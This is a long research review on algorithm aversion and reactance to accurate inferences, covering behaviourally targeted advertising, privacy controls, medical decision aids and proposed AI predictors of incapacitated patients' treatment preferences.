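*Not All AI Is Created Equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 results from two decades of experiments with 76,142 people. It found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21), meaning that responses to AI were about a fifth of a standard deviation less favourable than responses to humans. If responses follow a bell curve, about 58% of people judging a human would be more favourable than the average person judging AI, compared with 50% if there were no aversion. The aversion varied with the type of task and with what researchers called the AI, and it was smaller in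 more realistic studies.

That average may understate people's aversion to algorithms that predict taste. *AI aversion or appreciation* (2025), another meta-analysis, concludes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personalisation. Otherwise they are averse to it, with an average effect of −0.50, or about 69% instead of 58% in the same comparison. Recommending a joke or film requires personalisation, so by this account people should resist such recommendations even from a system they consider very capable.

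The two meta-analyses are hard to reconcile on whether people act on their aversion. If effects shrink in realistic studies, people may complain about AI in questionnaires and use it anyway. But *AI aversion or appreciation* found a stronger preference for AI in people's attitudes than in their behaviour, which suggests that they favour AI more in what they say than in what they do. There is also less evidence on behaviour, which accounts for only 67 of Zehnle and colleagues' 440 results.

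In *Automated Versus Human Agents* (2025), Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues analysed 943 results from 327 studies of customers dealing with robots, chatbots and algorithms. They conclude that customers may be sceptical of these agents but value their performance. In *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025), Schaap and Bosse describe three experiments in which 841 people chose between human and algorithmic decision-makers for financial and romantic matters. The experiments varied how much control participants would keep and how much they stood to gain. Both factors influenced their choices, to different degrees in financial and romantic matters, and there was little sign that participants avoided algorithms by default.

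Attempts to reduce aversion have also had modest effects in experiments. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) combined 89 results from 32 experiments and found an average reduction of 0.23. That is about as large as the average aversion in Zehnle and colleagues' analysis, although the two numbers come from different sets of studies.

It is less clear whether language models have changed people's attitudes. Zehnle and colleagues describe resistance to AI as rapidly evolving, and note that billions of people use AI through tools such as ChatGPT. But people can use a tool without trusting it much, and an average over two decades can't show how they feel today. Even a decline in resistance over time would be hard to interpret, because researchers now ask about different systems and tasks. Familiarity may not remove aversion, since *AI aversion or appreciation* found more aversion in countries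 where more people use the internet. Schaap and Bosse cite a 2023 study by Zhang and Gosline of persuasive writing by generative AI, which attributes the gap to favouritism towards humans rather than dislike of AI.

### Aversion without a threatened freedom

Most of these experiments can't show whether people felt reactance, because they measure whether people choose an algorithm, how much they trust it or how far they follow its advice. Few measure whether people felt the algorithm threatened their freedom. The subject matter also often makes reactance unlikely. In some of the 2015 studies, people forecast which American states had the most departing airline passengers, and a model that makes the same forecast doesn't restrict what anyone may do.

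Someone who prefers a joke recommended by a friend to one recommended by a machine is still letting somebody else choose. If recommendations made people feel less free, they should have resisted the friend's recommendation too, perhaps more strongly, since threats seem to provoke more reactance when they come from a person or something that resembles one. Algorithm aversion would count as reactance only if people felt that a machine's recommendation limited them in a way that a human's did not.

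Perceived accuracy can also make people either more or less likely to reject a prediction. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' research turned away from a model because they had seen it fail, whereas people in the 1970s card experiment defied the forecasts more often when they believed they were accurate.

*Maximizers’ Reactance to Algorithm-Recommended Options* (Kim, 2023) is one of the few papers to measure reactance to algorithms. It compared maximizers, who try to find the best possible option, with satisficers, who are content with one that is good enough. Maximizers felt more reactance towards options an algorithm recommended, and this made them less willing to adopt the algorithm. In a second study, maximizers were more likely to feel reactance when choosing was enjoyable or meaningful in itself than when it was only a means to an end.

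This fits Brehm's claim that reactance depends on how much a freedom matters to the person. Someone who enjoys spending an hour comparing guitars loses something when a website picks one, even the right one. However, maximizers have more reason to doubt that the recommended guitar is the best, and that doubt could explain some of their irritation. Brehm's theory would predict the same reaction to a shop assistant who picked the guitar, so the result may have more to do with people who like choosing than with algorithms.

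## Advertisements that reveal what was inferred about the viewer

In behavioural targeting, a company tracks what people click on, search for and buy, infers what type of person each of them is, and picks advertisements to match. Two people can see different advertisements on the same gossip site because one has been reading about environmental causes and the other has been searching for luxury cars and symphony tickets. Most viewers never find out what the company inferred about them.

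An ad for a restaurant normally describes only the restaurant. But if viewers know that an advertiser showed them the ad because of their browsing, the ad also implies that they are the sort of people who would eat there. It then reveals an inferred preference, although viewers have to work out what the inference was.

In a famous case, according to news reports from 2012, the American retailer Target correctly inferred from a teenager's purchases that she was pregnant and sent her pregnancy-related coupons before she had told her father. Kim, Barasz and John (2019), in *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?*, note that the case caused controversy partly because her family hadn't known. An accurate inference can therefore upset people by revealing a secret, even if it doesn't restrict their freedom.

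### Ads as labels

Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016), in *An Audience of One*, argue that a behaviourally targeted ad can act as a social label, a description of someone that changes how they see themselves. In an article for The Conversation, they mention a classic study in which people who had donated money were more likely to donate again if somebody had called them charitable. Cornelissen, Dewitte and colleagues (2007), in *Whatever people say I am, that's what I am*, found that people who had done something green for unrelated reasons saw their behaviour differently after being labelled environmentally minded. This resembles self-perception theory, which Johansson and colleagues used to explain why people came to like faces they had never chosen.

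In their first study, Summers and colleagues had 188 students spend ten minutes online, planning a trip and browsing sites of their choice. Every student then saw the same ad for an invented restaurant serving "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". One group saw a caption attributing the ad to their online activity, another saw a caption attributing it to demographic information such as age and gender, and a third saw no explanation. Students who thought the ad reflected their online activity were more likely than the others to say it suggested they had sophisticated tastes in food.

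They were also more interested in buying a discount coupon for the restaurant. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Can Behavioural Targeting Affect How We Think About Ourselves?* gives the averages for this study and the two that followed.

| Ad | What participants rated | Told that the ad reflected their behaviour | Not told so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | Interest in buying the coupon (1 to 7) | 4.18 | 3.56 |
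| Luxury watch | Their own sophistication (1 to 7) | 5.15 | 4.36 |
| Environmentally friendly speaker | How green their habits were | 4.71 | 4.44 |

Students who saw the demographic caption rated their interest in the coupon at 3.39, about the same as students who saw no caption. Age and gender reveal little about an individual, so being targeted for them is not very flattering. In the speaker study, people who thought the ad reflected their behaviour were also more willing to donate to an environmental charity, which the ad had not asked them to do.

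The psychologist Paul Marsden, in *Transparent Behavioural Targeting Boosts Ad Effectiveness by 17%*, suspects a simpler explanation, that the caption reminded people of their past behaviour and so brought related behaviour to mind. The watch study provides some evidence against this. The researchers prompted one group to think about sophistication before they saw the ad, and this group rated their own sophistication at only 4.54, so having the idea in mind was apparently not enough. But thinking about sophistication in general is different from remembering one's own sophisticated moments, so Marsden could still be partly right.

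### A label that has to fit

The fourth study tested whether people accept any label an advertiser implies. Summers and colleagues asked 269 adults how interested they were in outdoor pursuits, then showed them an ad that associated a hot chocolate brand with either the great outdoors or the great indoors. Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) reports that targeted ads for outdoor products had no effect on people with no interest in outdoor activities. These people seem to have dismissed the label as a mistake. Reactance might instead have led them to describe themselves as even less outdoorsy.

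People with little interest in the outdoors rated their outdoorsiness at 3.71 out of 7 when they thought an ad was untargeted, and at 2.23 when they thought it reflected their behaviour. This drop of about 1.5 points is larger than any shift in the table. Oetting, in *How Targeted Ads Change the Way We Think About Ourselves*, quotes the paper's description of an ad "accurately targeted for someone who does not like outdoor activities", so they had most likely seen the indoor ad and moved towards what it implied. The drop would be a boomerang effect only if they had seen the outdoor ad.

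This counts against the idea that an accurate inference provokes resistance. However, Summers and colleagues did not target any of the ads, so "accurate" here means only that the label happened to suit the person. They suspect that perceived accuracy matters more than actual accuracy. The students in the first study had little reason to think that ten minutes of browsing had revealed a refined palate, so accepting the label was a mild case of over-acceptance.

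The averages may also hide some students who resisted the label, as they did with some of Wu and colleagues' shoppers. But those shoppers were told directly how brand conscious they were, whereas the students had to infer from the ad that they had been labeled sophisticated. Most of the labels were also flattering, and people have little reason to resist a compliment.

An ad can act as a label only for people who know it was meant for them, and outside the laboratory few people would notice that an ad reflects their behaviour. American advertisers can mark such ads with a small blue triangle, the AdChoices icon, but in the surveys from 2013 to 2015 that Oetting cites, the share of people who recognised it ranged from 6% to 37%.

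### Where the information came from

Kim and colleagues studied what happens when an advertiser does explain itself. They started from the rules people follow offline about personal information. A woman who is trying to lose weight may tell two friends about it, but she would probably object if one friend told the other. She would probably also object if a friend who hadn't heard about the diet guessed aloud that she was on one, even correctly.

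They then asked 149 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that Facebook should use each of 30 kinds of information to choose ads. The answers followed the same rules. People were more accepting of information from Facebook itself (4.58) than from other websites (3.05), and of things they had stated about themselves (4.08) than of things Facebook had inferred (3.11).

Two experiments tested whether these preferences affect people's interest in a product. In the first, 449 people browsed a list of films, either within the survey or on what was clearly a separate website. They then saw an ad for an invented online bookstore. In the second, 348 people answered three demographic questions to build a "shopper profile" and later saw an ad for an online art gallery. In each experiment, some people also saw a note beside the ad explaining why it appeared.

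| Ad | Explanation beside the ad | Interest in the product (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Bookstore | None | 3.87 |
| Bookstore | Clicks on the same site | 3.56 |
| Bookstore | Clicks on another site | 2.83 |
| Art gallery | None | 2.96 |
| Art gallery | Information the person had stated | 3.10 |
| Art gallery | Information the company had inferred | 2.52 |

Compared with giving no explanation, telling people that the information came from another site lowered their interest by about a point, and telling them that the company had inferred it lowered their interest by about 0.4 points. The more acceptable explanations made no reliable difference, so telling people about a practice they approve of did not help the advertiser, at least on an unfamiliar site.

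Doubts about accuracy are unlikely to explain the drop. Kim and colleagues asked separate groups how well an ad based on each kind of information would fit their needs. Ratings were almost identical for information from the same site (4.55) and from another site (4.53). Stated information scored slightly higher than inferred information (4.86 against 4.54), but with only 114 people this difference could easily be chance.

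The researchers asked people whether privacy or personalisation mattered more to them when they saw the ad, and the answers statistically accounted for part of the drop in interest. This is evidence of privacy discomfort. The drop resembles reactance, but the researchers didn't ask whether people felt their freedom was threatened, and losing interest in a bookstore doesn't show that they wanted to regain any freedom.

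Surprise probably also contributes. Kim and colleagues cite a 2015 finding that fewer than 20% of consumers realised they were sharing their web-surfing history when using a standard browser. Most assumed that companies collect only what people deliberately tell them. Someone who believes this learns from the note about inference that the company has been watching them and has drawn a conclusion about them. The note also left out what the company had inferred, so people could imagine something worse than an interest in paintings.

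The results seem to conflict with those of Summers and colleagues, whose participants wanted a coupon more when they thought the ad reflected their online activity. Those students had also been browsing other websites, the source of information that put off Kim and colleagues' participants. The content of the ads could explain the difference, because the restaurant ad carried a compliment, whereas an ad for a bookstore implies little about someone who has been reading about films. The wording could also matter, because the note in the bookstore experiment mentioned a "third-party website", which suggests that one company has been passing information to another, while "your online activity" does not.

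Age may be another factor. Summers and colleagues write in The Conversation that older consumers are more likely to find behavioural targeting intrusive, while most of their students like it. But the adults in their hot chocolate study were about 35 on average, much like the participants in the bookstore experiment, so age can't be the whole explanation.

### Sites that people trust

Explanations can increase interest when people trust the site. Kim and colleagues asked 462 Facebook users to look up Facebook's explanation for the first ad in their newsfeed and say what kinds of information it mentioned. People were more interested in the product when the explanation mentioned more acceptable kinds of information, but only if they trusted Facebook at least moderately. The study used real ads and explanations but did not assign them at random, so the ads with more acceptable explanations may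 simply have been for better products.

The researchers also ran two randomised experiments on websites where members of loyalty programmes spend their points. On one site, 9,079 users saw a list of products headed either "Recommended" or "Recommended based on your clicks on our site". The longer heading raised the average click rate for the products from 0.09 to 0.10 and the average time spent on their pages from 6.4 to 8.5 seconds. It also increased spending on the recommended products. On the other site, with 1,862 users, a heading that attributed the recommendations to what members had shared with the company raised the click rate from 0.08 to 0.12 but did not increase spending.

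Here people learned that a company had used their data to predict what they wanted, and they paid more attention to the resulting ads. However, the headings named only the kinds of information that people accept companies using. Kim and colleagues did not test how members would have responded to "based on what we inferred about you". They also did not vary trust, so something else about loyalty sites may explain the gains.

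*Unraveling the personalization paradox*, by Aguirre, Mahr and colleagues, suggests that consent also matters. They report that clicks on Facebook ads dropped sharply when customers realised that a company had collected their information without permission. They attribute this to a feeling of vulnerability, which is closer to fear of what the company might do with the information than to a wish to defend a choice.

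### Personal details without a reason

People can also react badly to facts they willingly shared. In a 2008 study led by the marketing professor Tiffany Barnett White, students responded to marketing emails that contained different amounts of information about them, from little more than a name and home town to details such as their reading or cooking preferences. The University of Illinois' *Personal information in e-mail marketing can backfire, study indicates* explains that the students had supplied the information themselves, so it was neither wrong nor secretly collected.

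Emails containing a lot of personal information put students off when the offer seemed of little use and the email didn't explain how the information related to it. For example, a recipient may wonder why an email offering cheap car insurance mentions that they like Italian cooking, but the connection is obvious if the offer is for a pasta machine. When the offer was valuable and the email justified its use of personal information, the amount of that information made no difference.

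White and colleagues call the response "personalization reactance". It is one of the clearer cases of people resisting a message that is right about them, since neither error nor a hidden source can explain it. But White's comments suggest that consumers are suspicious of the seller's motive. White told the University of Illinois that consumers see so many of these tactics that "they start to seem like tricks", and that companies have to convince them otherwise. A justification would help with that suspicion. It is less obvious why a justification would restore a freedom, although a good reason may make a pushy message feel less pushy.

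Ads that target a broad group can seem less fair, but here too people are more receptive when an ad gives a reason for the targeting, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. In one experiment, nearly 400 Black participants rated the fairness of ads for Band-Aids from 1 to 9. The average was 6.99 when they believed the ads were for a general audience, and 6.24 when they read that the advertiser was targeting only Black consumers with designs it thought they would find more appealing. The participants seem to have objected to the targeting as unfair, which is another way to dislike an inference without feeling that it limits one's choices.

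### When Facebook changed its privacy settings

The best evidence on control came about by accident. *Social Networks, Personalized Advertising, and Privacy Controls* (Tucker, 2014) analysed a Facebook campaign by a charity that pays for girls in East Africa to attend school. The charity targeted graduates of 20 American colleges and fans of 19 celebrities and writers who had supported girls' education or the empowerment of African women. It randomised whether the ad mentioned the fact used to select the viewer. The personalised version for fans began "As a fan of" the celebrity "you know that strong women matter", and the other version left out "As a fan of" and the celebrity's name.

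Both versions of the ad went to the same groups of people and relied on the same data, so any difference in how people responded must have come from revealing the data. People had put this data on their own profiles, which means the ads that revealed it repeated stated preferences rather than inferred ones.

Partway through the campaign, in May 2010, Facebook responded to heavy criticism by replacing its more than 170 privacy options with a much simpler system. Users could now hide their friend lists and more easily stop outside applications from seeing their information. Advertisers could target and personalise ads exactly as before.

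Tucker compared clicks during the two and a half weeks before and after the change. Before it, the personalised ads did somewhat worse than the versions that left out the personal fact. Afterwards, people were nearly twice as likely to click on the personalised ads as they had been before, while clicks on the other ads didn't change significantly. Users had gained control over something related to the ads, though not over the ads themselves. A little control also had a large effect in Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting experiments.

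The improvement was larger when the ad mentioned a rarer fact about the viewer. In Tucker's example, more than three million Facebook users listed cooking among their likes, but only 6,180 listed kimchi, so someone who sees an ad that mentions kimchi has more reason to think a company has picked them out. The improvement was also larger among groups whose friends more often used privacy settings to keep their names out of ads, though Tucker measured this two years later and had to assume that friends have similar attitudes to privacy.

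People don't seem to have clicked out of curiosity about how the charity knew so much, since clicks were just as closely related to the number of people who went on to follow the charity's page after the change as before it. Tucker also adjusted for news coverage of Facebook and privacy. But the 79 versions of the campaign drew only 1,995 clicks in total, and Facebook changed several things at once. As Tucker acknowledges, users may have come to trust the company more as well as feeling more in control.

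### Measuring reactance to an accurate ad

Clicks don't measure what people felt, so Tucker also ran an online experiment with 178 people. They first answered questions about their education, then saw a discount ad on a mock social network. The ad mentioned either the name of their high school or only the state it was in. Some participants read that the site had been praised for its easy privacy controls, and others that it had been criticized for poor ones. The table gives differences from the first row, in points on seven-point scales.

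| Fact in the ad | Site's privacy controls | Reactance | Willingness to click |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Poor | 0 | 0 |
| State | Good | +0.27 | −0.96 |
| High school | Poor | +0.95 | −0.89 |
| High school | Good | +0.42 | −0.18 |

Compared with naming the state, naming the school raised reactance by almost a point when controls were poor, but by only 0.15 points when they were good. The ad was always accurate because participants had typed in the information themselves. A correct statement about someone can therefore raise their score on a reactance questionnaire, and a sense of control over personal data can remove most of the increase.

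The results for clicking are less consistent. On the site with good controls, people were more willing to click on the ad that named their school than on the one that named the state. But willingness to click was highest among people who saw the vaguer state ad on the site with poor controls. Good controls seem to have made that ad less attractive, which neither reactance nor privacy discomfort would predict. Tucker suggests that some people on the site with poor controls wanted to click to investigate the ad.

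This questionnaire also mixes reactance with other complaints. Its seven questions covered how interfering, intrusive, forced, unwelcome, discomforting and manipulative the ad seemed, and how much it seemed to limit freedom, so privacy discomfort or suspicion of a sales trick could also produce a high score. The effect of privacy controls doesn't separate these explanations, because control over personal data should reduce privacy discomfort at least as much as it reduces reactance. A stronger test would keep the privacy settings the same and add a reminder that the viewer is free to ignore the offer.

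## Medical tools that tell patients which treatment fits their values

Some medical tools ask patients how much they care about outcomes such as living longer or avoiding side effects, then calculate which treatment fits their answers and show them the result. Patients therefore know what information the tool used, whereas advertisers usually infer what people want without asking. Patients also have little reason to suspect a sales trick. If they still resist an accurate result, they can't be reacting to hidden data.

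These tools are one kind of patient decision aid. Decision aids are leaflets, videos, websites or programs that explain the options for a medical decision and help people choose. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways of helping people work out what matters to them. Implicit methods describe the options well enough for people to imagine living with each one. Explicit methods give people an exercise, such as listing pros and cons, ranking outcomes or dividing a fixed number of points among them.

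Multicriteria decision analysis uses a model to work out which treatment fits a patient's values, whereas many explicit methods leave patients to draw that conclusion themselves. *Patient decision aid based on multi-criteria decision analysis for disease-modifying drugs*, which describes a tool for people with multiple sclerosis, explains that this approach suits decisions in which no option is best in every respect.

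### Weighing a stroke against a bleed

Atrial fibrillation, a form of irregular heartbeat, makes strokes more likely. Anticoagulants, which slow blood clotting, cut the risk of the most common kind of stroke by 65% but roughly double the risk of major bleeding outside the skull. Guidelines do not settle whether people with a borderline risk of stroke should take them.

Suppose a patient with a borderline risk uses a tool that scores both options from 0 to 100 on three outcomes. The patient gives each outcome a weight, and the weights add up to 1. All the numbers here are made up.

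| Outcome | Score with the drug | Score without the drug | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a stroke | 80 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Avoiding serious bleeding | 50 | 80 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Avoiding tablets and check-ups | 60 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The tool multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. With the first weights, the total is (0.50 × 80) + (0.30 × 50) + (0.20 × 60) = 67 for taking the drug and 64 for not taking it, so the tool recommends the drug. With the second weights, the totals are 65.5 and 66, so it recommends not taking the drug.

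The medical facts haven't changed, and the patient has only moved 0.05 of the weight from strokes to bleeding. Few people know so precisely how much they fear a stroke, so the same patient could get opposite advice on Monday and Thursday, even with correct arithmetic both times. A tool can make its advice less misleading by showing that the totals are almost equal.

Dorsch, Flynn and colleagues (2025), in *A Web-Based Tool to Perform a Values Clarification for Stroke Prevention*, tested a simpler version. They asked 673 Americans aged 45 to 64 to imagine they had just learned that they had atrial fibrillation and a borderline risk of stroke. Everyone read the same basic information. Some also saw a picture of their risk, and others saw the picture and a slider. Moving the slider towards avoiding a stroke moved a pointer towards starting the drug, and moving it towards avoiding bleeding moved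 the pointer the other way.

Adding the slider to the picture made no detectable difference. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw only the text rated their likelihood of taking the drug at 58.3, compared with 51.4 for those who also saw the picture and 51.9 for those who had both the picture and the slider. About two-thirds of each picture group felt confident about their decision on all four of the researchers' questions, compared with 61% of the text group, a difference that could be due to chance.

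These averages can't show whether people followed the pointer, because it pointed in different directions for different people. People also learned little from it. Someone who has just dragged a slider towards avoiding strokes is unlikely to be surprised when the tool suggests a drug that prevents them. A calculation with several outcomes is more like an inference, because people can't easily predict what it will recommend.

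### What the trials measured

Witteman and colleagues screened 30,648 records for randomised trials of explicit methods and found 33 articles, which covered 43 methods. Participants faced a real decision in just over half of the trials and imagined one in most of the others.

Eleven trials reported the share of people who chose an option that conflicted with their stated values. Explicit methods lowered this share by 4 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 6. At that rate, about 25 people would have to use such a method for one more to choose in line with their stated values.

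Across fourteen trials, explicit methods lowered decisional conflict by an average of 0.20 standard deviations, a small effect. Decisional conflict is a questionnaire measure of how unsure, uninformed and unsupported people feel about a decision.

Methods based on decision analysis were better than other explicit methods at matching patients' choices to their values, but not reliably better at reducing decisional conflict. Trials of open discussion did not produce strong results, although some researchers consider an unhurried conversation with a health professional the best way to clarify values.

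The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to show people what their answers imply. Across the pooled trials, methods that showed this had no significant advantage. But in the few studies that compared explicit methods directly, people who saw how well the options matched their values did somewhat better. People seem to like seeing the result. In a 2006 study by Feldman-Stewart and others, 90 men imagining they had early prostate cancer preferred an exercise that ended with a calculated summary to the same exercise without one. If the summary had made them feel less free, they should have preferred to reach the conclusion themselves.

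The improvement in people's choices is hard to interpret because researchers count a choice as matching someone's values if it fits the ratings the person gave, and a calculated recommendation also fits those ratings. Someone who sets the sliders carelessly and then follows the recommendation therefore counts as a success, although this is over-acceptance. Witteman and colleagues acknowledge that decision analysis may do well partly because the method resembles the measure of success. Someone who defies a correct recommendation out of annoyance would count as a failure, so the average improvement suggests only that any such defiance was too rare to outweigh other people's movement towards their stated values.

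We can't tell from the trials whether people felt reactance, since hardly anyone seems to have measured it. Witteman and colleagues sorted the outcomes into 17 groups, including worry, knowledge, satisfaction and later health, but none was reactance. A fall in decisional conflict doesn't rule it out, because a patient can be sure about a decision and still resent the tool that recommended it. Lower regret doesn't rule it out either. Regret fell in a trial of decision analysis with 156 men newly diagnosed with prostate cancer, but someone may be glad of a treatment and still have disliked how they chose it.

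Decision analysis has also had only modest effects on what patients do. In a 2003 trial with 217 people who had newly diagnosed high blood pressure, it increased their knowledge and reduced decisional conflict but did not change whether they chose to take medication. In *Two decision aids for mode of delivery among women* (2007), a trial with pregnant women who had previously had a caesarean section, 37% of the group that used decision analysis gave birth vaginally, compared with 30% of those who received usual care. This difference could be due to chance (the adjusted odds ratio was 1.42, with a confidence interval from 0.94 to 2.14), although Witteman and colleagues list it as an increase. *Decision-making about mode of delivery after previous caesarean section* (2007), which describes how researchers developed the tools used in this trial, reports that women generally saw them as a welcome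 addition to their antenatal care.

### A test that the tool advised against

An Australian study provides one of the clearest examples of people not doing what a tool recommended. In *The Role of Personalised Choice in Decision Support*, Salkeld, Cunich and colleagues (2016) gave 1,447 men aged 40 to 69 an online decision aid about the PSA test, a blood test that can help find prostate cancer early but can also lead to needless biopsies and harmful treatment. Each man said how much various outcomes mattered to him. The tool multiplied these weights by the probability of each outcome and displayed an "opinion" on whether he should have the test.

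The researchers randomly assigned about half of the men to weigh a fixed list of five outcomes: loss of life, needless biopsies, and urinary, bowel and sexual problems. The others could choose from ten, including the burden on carers, overdiagnosis and the regret they might feel later.

| | Fixed list | Own choice of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's opinion favoured the test | 5% | 62% |
| Likely to see a doctor about the test, asked before using the tool | 57% | 58% |
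| Likely to see a doctor about the test, asked afterwards | 60% | 68% |

The article's text gives 61% for the fixed-list group's earlier intentions, but its counts add up to 57%.

Salkeld and colleagues don't report how many men followed their own result, but their figures set a minimum for how many did not. The tool advised 692 men in the fixed-list group against the test. At least 398 of them (58%) were still likely to see a doctor about it, even assuming that every other man in the group was too. Some may only have wanted to discuss the advice, since the question was about consulting a doctor, not having the test.

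This looks more like indifference than reactance. If the advice had provoked men to defy it, they should have wanted the test more after using the tool. Their intentions to have it rose by less than three percentage points, and there was no comparison group without advice.

The tool's recommendation may have had some influence. The article's abstract reports no difference in intentions between the two groups, but after using the tool they differed by nearly nine points, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.005). That difference is still small compared with the 57-point gap in what the tool recommended. The longer list may also have changed men's minds directly, by making them think about regret or the burden on their families.

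The men who ignored the fixed-list version may have had a more accurate view of their own values than it gave them. Random assignment made the two groups similar, and both gave the highest average weight to avoiding loss of life. Yet the tool recommended the test to few men in one group and most in the other, so it can't have been right about what both groups wanted. Almost four in five men who could include regret did so, but the fixed list left it out. A man who rejected that version's recommendation may have been disagreeing with an incomplete account of what he cared about.

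The men also rated the quality of their decision from 0 to 1, averaging 0.67 with the fixed list and 0.69 with their own choice of outcomes. One of the rating's eight elements was a sense of control over the decision, which is close to what reactance researchers ask about. But Salkeld and colleagues report only the combined score, so a drop in the men's sense of control might not show.

### Questions that are hard to answer

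Sliders are easy to use, but they may not measure people's values well. The standard gamble is a more demanding method. A patient imagines choosing between living with the effects of a stroke for the rest of their life and taking a gamble that restores perfect health with probability p and otherwise kills them at once. If the two options seem equally good to the patient when p is 0.7, life after a stroke gets a value of 0.7.

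For *Medical communication and technology* (2007), Kaner, Heaven and colleagues filmed 29 consultations in which older British patients with atrial fibrillation discussed whether to take the anticoagulant warfarin. The median consultation took 21 minutes when the doctor used paper guidelines and 31 minutes with a computer program that showed the patient's individual risks. It took 44 minutes with a program that also used the standard gamble and showed patients the result of a decision analysis. The gamble typically took about a third of the consultation.

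The researchers stopped using the third method early because patients had trouble understanding the gamble, so only eight of the filmed consultations included it. A patient who didn't understand the questions has good reason to doubt a recommendation based on the answers, even if the program calculated it correctly.

Another approach is to infer people's values from their choices between whole treatments. Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues tried this in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (2024) with 282 Dutch people who had experienced a cancer other than lung cancer. Participants imagined having early lung cancer and choosing between surgery and precisely targeted radiotherapy, with about equal chances of survival.

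One group compared 12 pairs of unnamed treatments. One treatment might have severe side effects but a high chance of success, and the other almost no side effects but a low chance. The program chose each person's next pair based on their earlier answers. At the end, it showed them which treatment features mattered most to them, but not which treatment fitted best.

The program comes closer than a slider to telling people what they really want, because it works out their priorities from their choices. People who used it were more likely than people who did no values exercise to prefer the treatment that matched their priorities, but they felt no clearer about their values and no less conflicted.

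The apparent improvement could partly come from how the researchers measured it. They decided to study the match between values and preferences only after collecting the data. For people who had used the program, the researchers used its inference as the measure of what mattered to them. People in the comparison group ranked the features after stating a preferred treatment. If the program was wrong about someone and they believed it, their choice could still count as a match. The researchers did not ask whether people found the feedback accurate or resented it.

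### The fear that a machine will overlook what is special

People who use a decision aid can tell it what they care about, but they may worry that other medical AI will treat them like everyone else. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that people were less likely to use healthcare when a machine provided it, and would pay less for it. Participants were also less attentive to differences in performance when the provider was a machine.

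Longoni and colleagues attribute people's resistance to medical AI to uniqueness neglect, the worry that AI will overlook what is unique about them. The resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unique. It disappeared when the researchers described the care as personalised, when the care was for somebody else, or when the AI only supported a human doctor's decision. Logg and colleagues' participants were similarly willing to use an algorithm's advice about a stranger's taste.

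Uniqueness neglect is almost the opposite of reactance to an accurate inference. If people disliked AI because it might infer too much about them, a promise of personalised care should have put them off further. But that promise concerned diagnosis and treatment, and patients who welcome a machine that considers their unusual symptoms may still object to one that tells them what they value.

People who resist medical AI may still accept it if it is good enough. In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) reply to a commentary that asked whether people reject a provider just for being a machine or weigh this against other considerations. They say they had claimed only that people resist AI when all else is equal. In the original experiments, people preferred the AI when they knew it performed better than the human.

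*Uniqueness neglect on consumer resistance to AI* (2023) investigated the link between uniqueness neglect and resistance in four further studies. *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* reports substantial resistance to AI across racial and ethnic groups and for both milder and more severe diseases. Resistance persisted even when the AI was demonstrably more accurate and the patient's own doctor encouraged them to use it, although both of these reduced it.

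A doctor's promise to explain the AI's advice and incorporate it into the final decision did not help. This is surprising, because people in Longoni and colleagues' experiments accepted AI that supported a doctor. Bonezzi had recommended in an NYU Stern press release that physicians endorse AI's recommendations to make patients more receptive. Perhaps patients want to hear that their doctor trusts the AI, not just that the doctor will take its advice into account.

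*Drivers and social implications of Artificial Intelligence adoption in healthcare* cites research in which people trusted medical AI less than a physician, even though the AI performed equally well and suggested the treatment they wanted. This looks more like algorithm aversion than reactance, since a physician's suggestion puts at least as much pressure on the patient.

### Predicting the wishes of patients who cannot speak

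All these people could reject the machine's advice, but someone in a coma or with advanced dementia may be unable to. The decision then usually falls to a close relative. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* points out that most people never write down their wishes in an advance directive, and that these directives often don't cover the situation that arises.

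In many countries, a relative deciding for a patient must try to make the decision the patient would have made, a standard called substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a question, what the patient would choose now if they were able to, and a moral claim, that the right decision is the one that matches the answer. The article cites a systematic review which suggests that relatives get the answer wrong in about a third of cases.

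*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes the patient preference predictor, a statistical model that Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed in 2014 to estimate the probability that an incapacitated patient would want a given treatment. Researchers would survey large numbers of people about their characteristics, health, attitudes and experiences, and ask which treatments they would want in various hypothetical situations. The model would then make its estimate by comparing the patient with the people in the survey. Rid and Wendler thought it could predict an average person's preferences at least as accurately as relatives do.

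Suppose 80% of the survey respondents who resemble a patient would refuse a ventilator if they were never going to recognise their family again. The model would give an 80% probability that the patient would refuse it too. If it followed the majority view for every such patient, it would be right four times in five, whereas relatives are right two times in three. But it couldn't distinguish the patients who would want the ventilator from those who wouldn't. The joke recommender had a similar advantage in accuracy over friends and relatives.

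Someone who fears that a machine will overlook what is special about them would find this disturbing. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, proposed a version based on the individual, a language model further trained on information about the patient. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* says this information could include a person's digital footprint, such as their social media activity. In a later defence, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, proponents compare the model to a "digital psychological twin" of the patient.

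They also describe a predictor that has not been built, so the case for it rests on what it might achieve. Checking its accuracy would be difficult. Researchers could compare its predictions with the answers of people who can still speak, but healthy people may be wrong about what they would want after a severe stroke. The patients who most need the predictor never make a later choice that researchers could compare with its prediction.

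Personal data may also fail to show the values a patient endorses, which the prediction needs to capture. Years of messages show what someone said and did, often while healthy and with an audience in mind. They might show that a woman complained about every hospital visit, but not whether she would endure a long stay to see her grandchildren grow up, because she may never have written about that.

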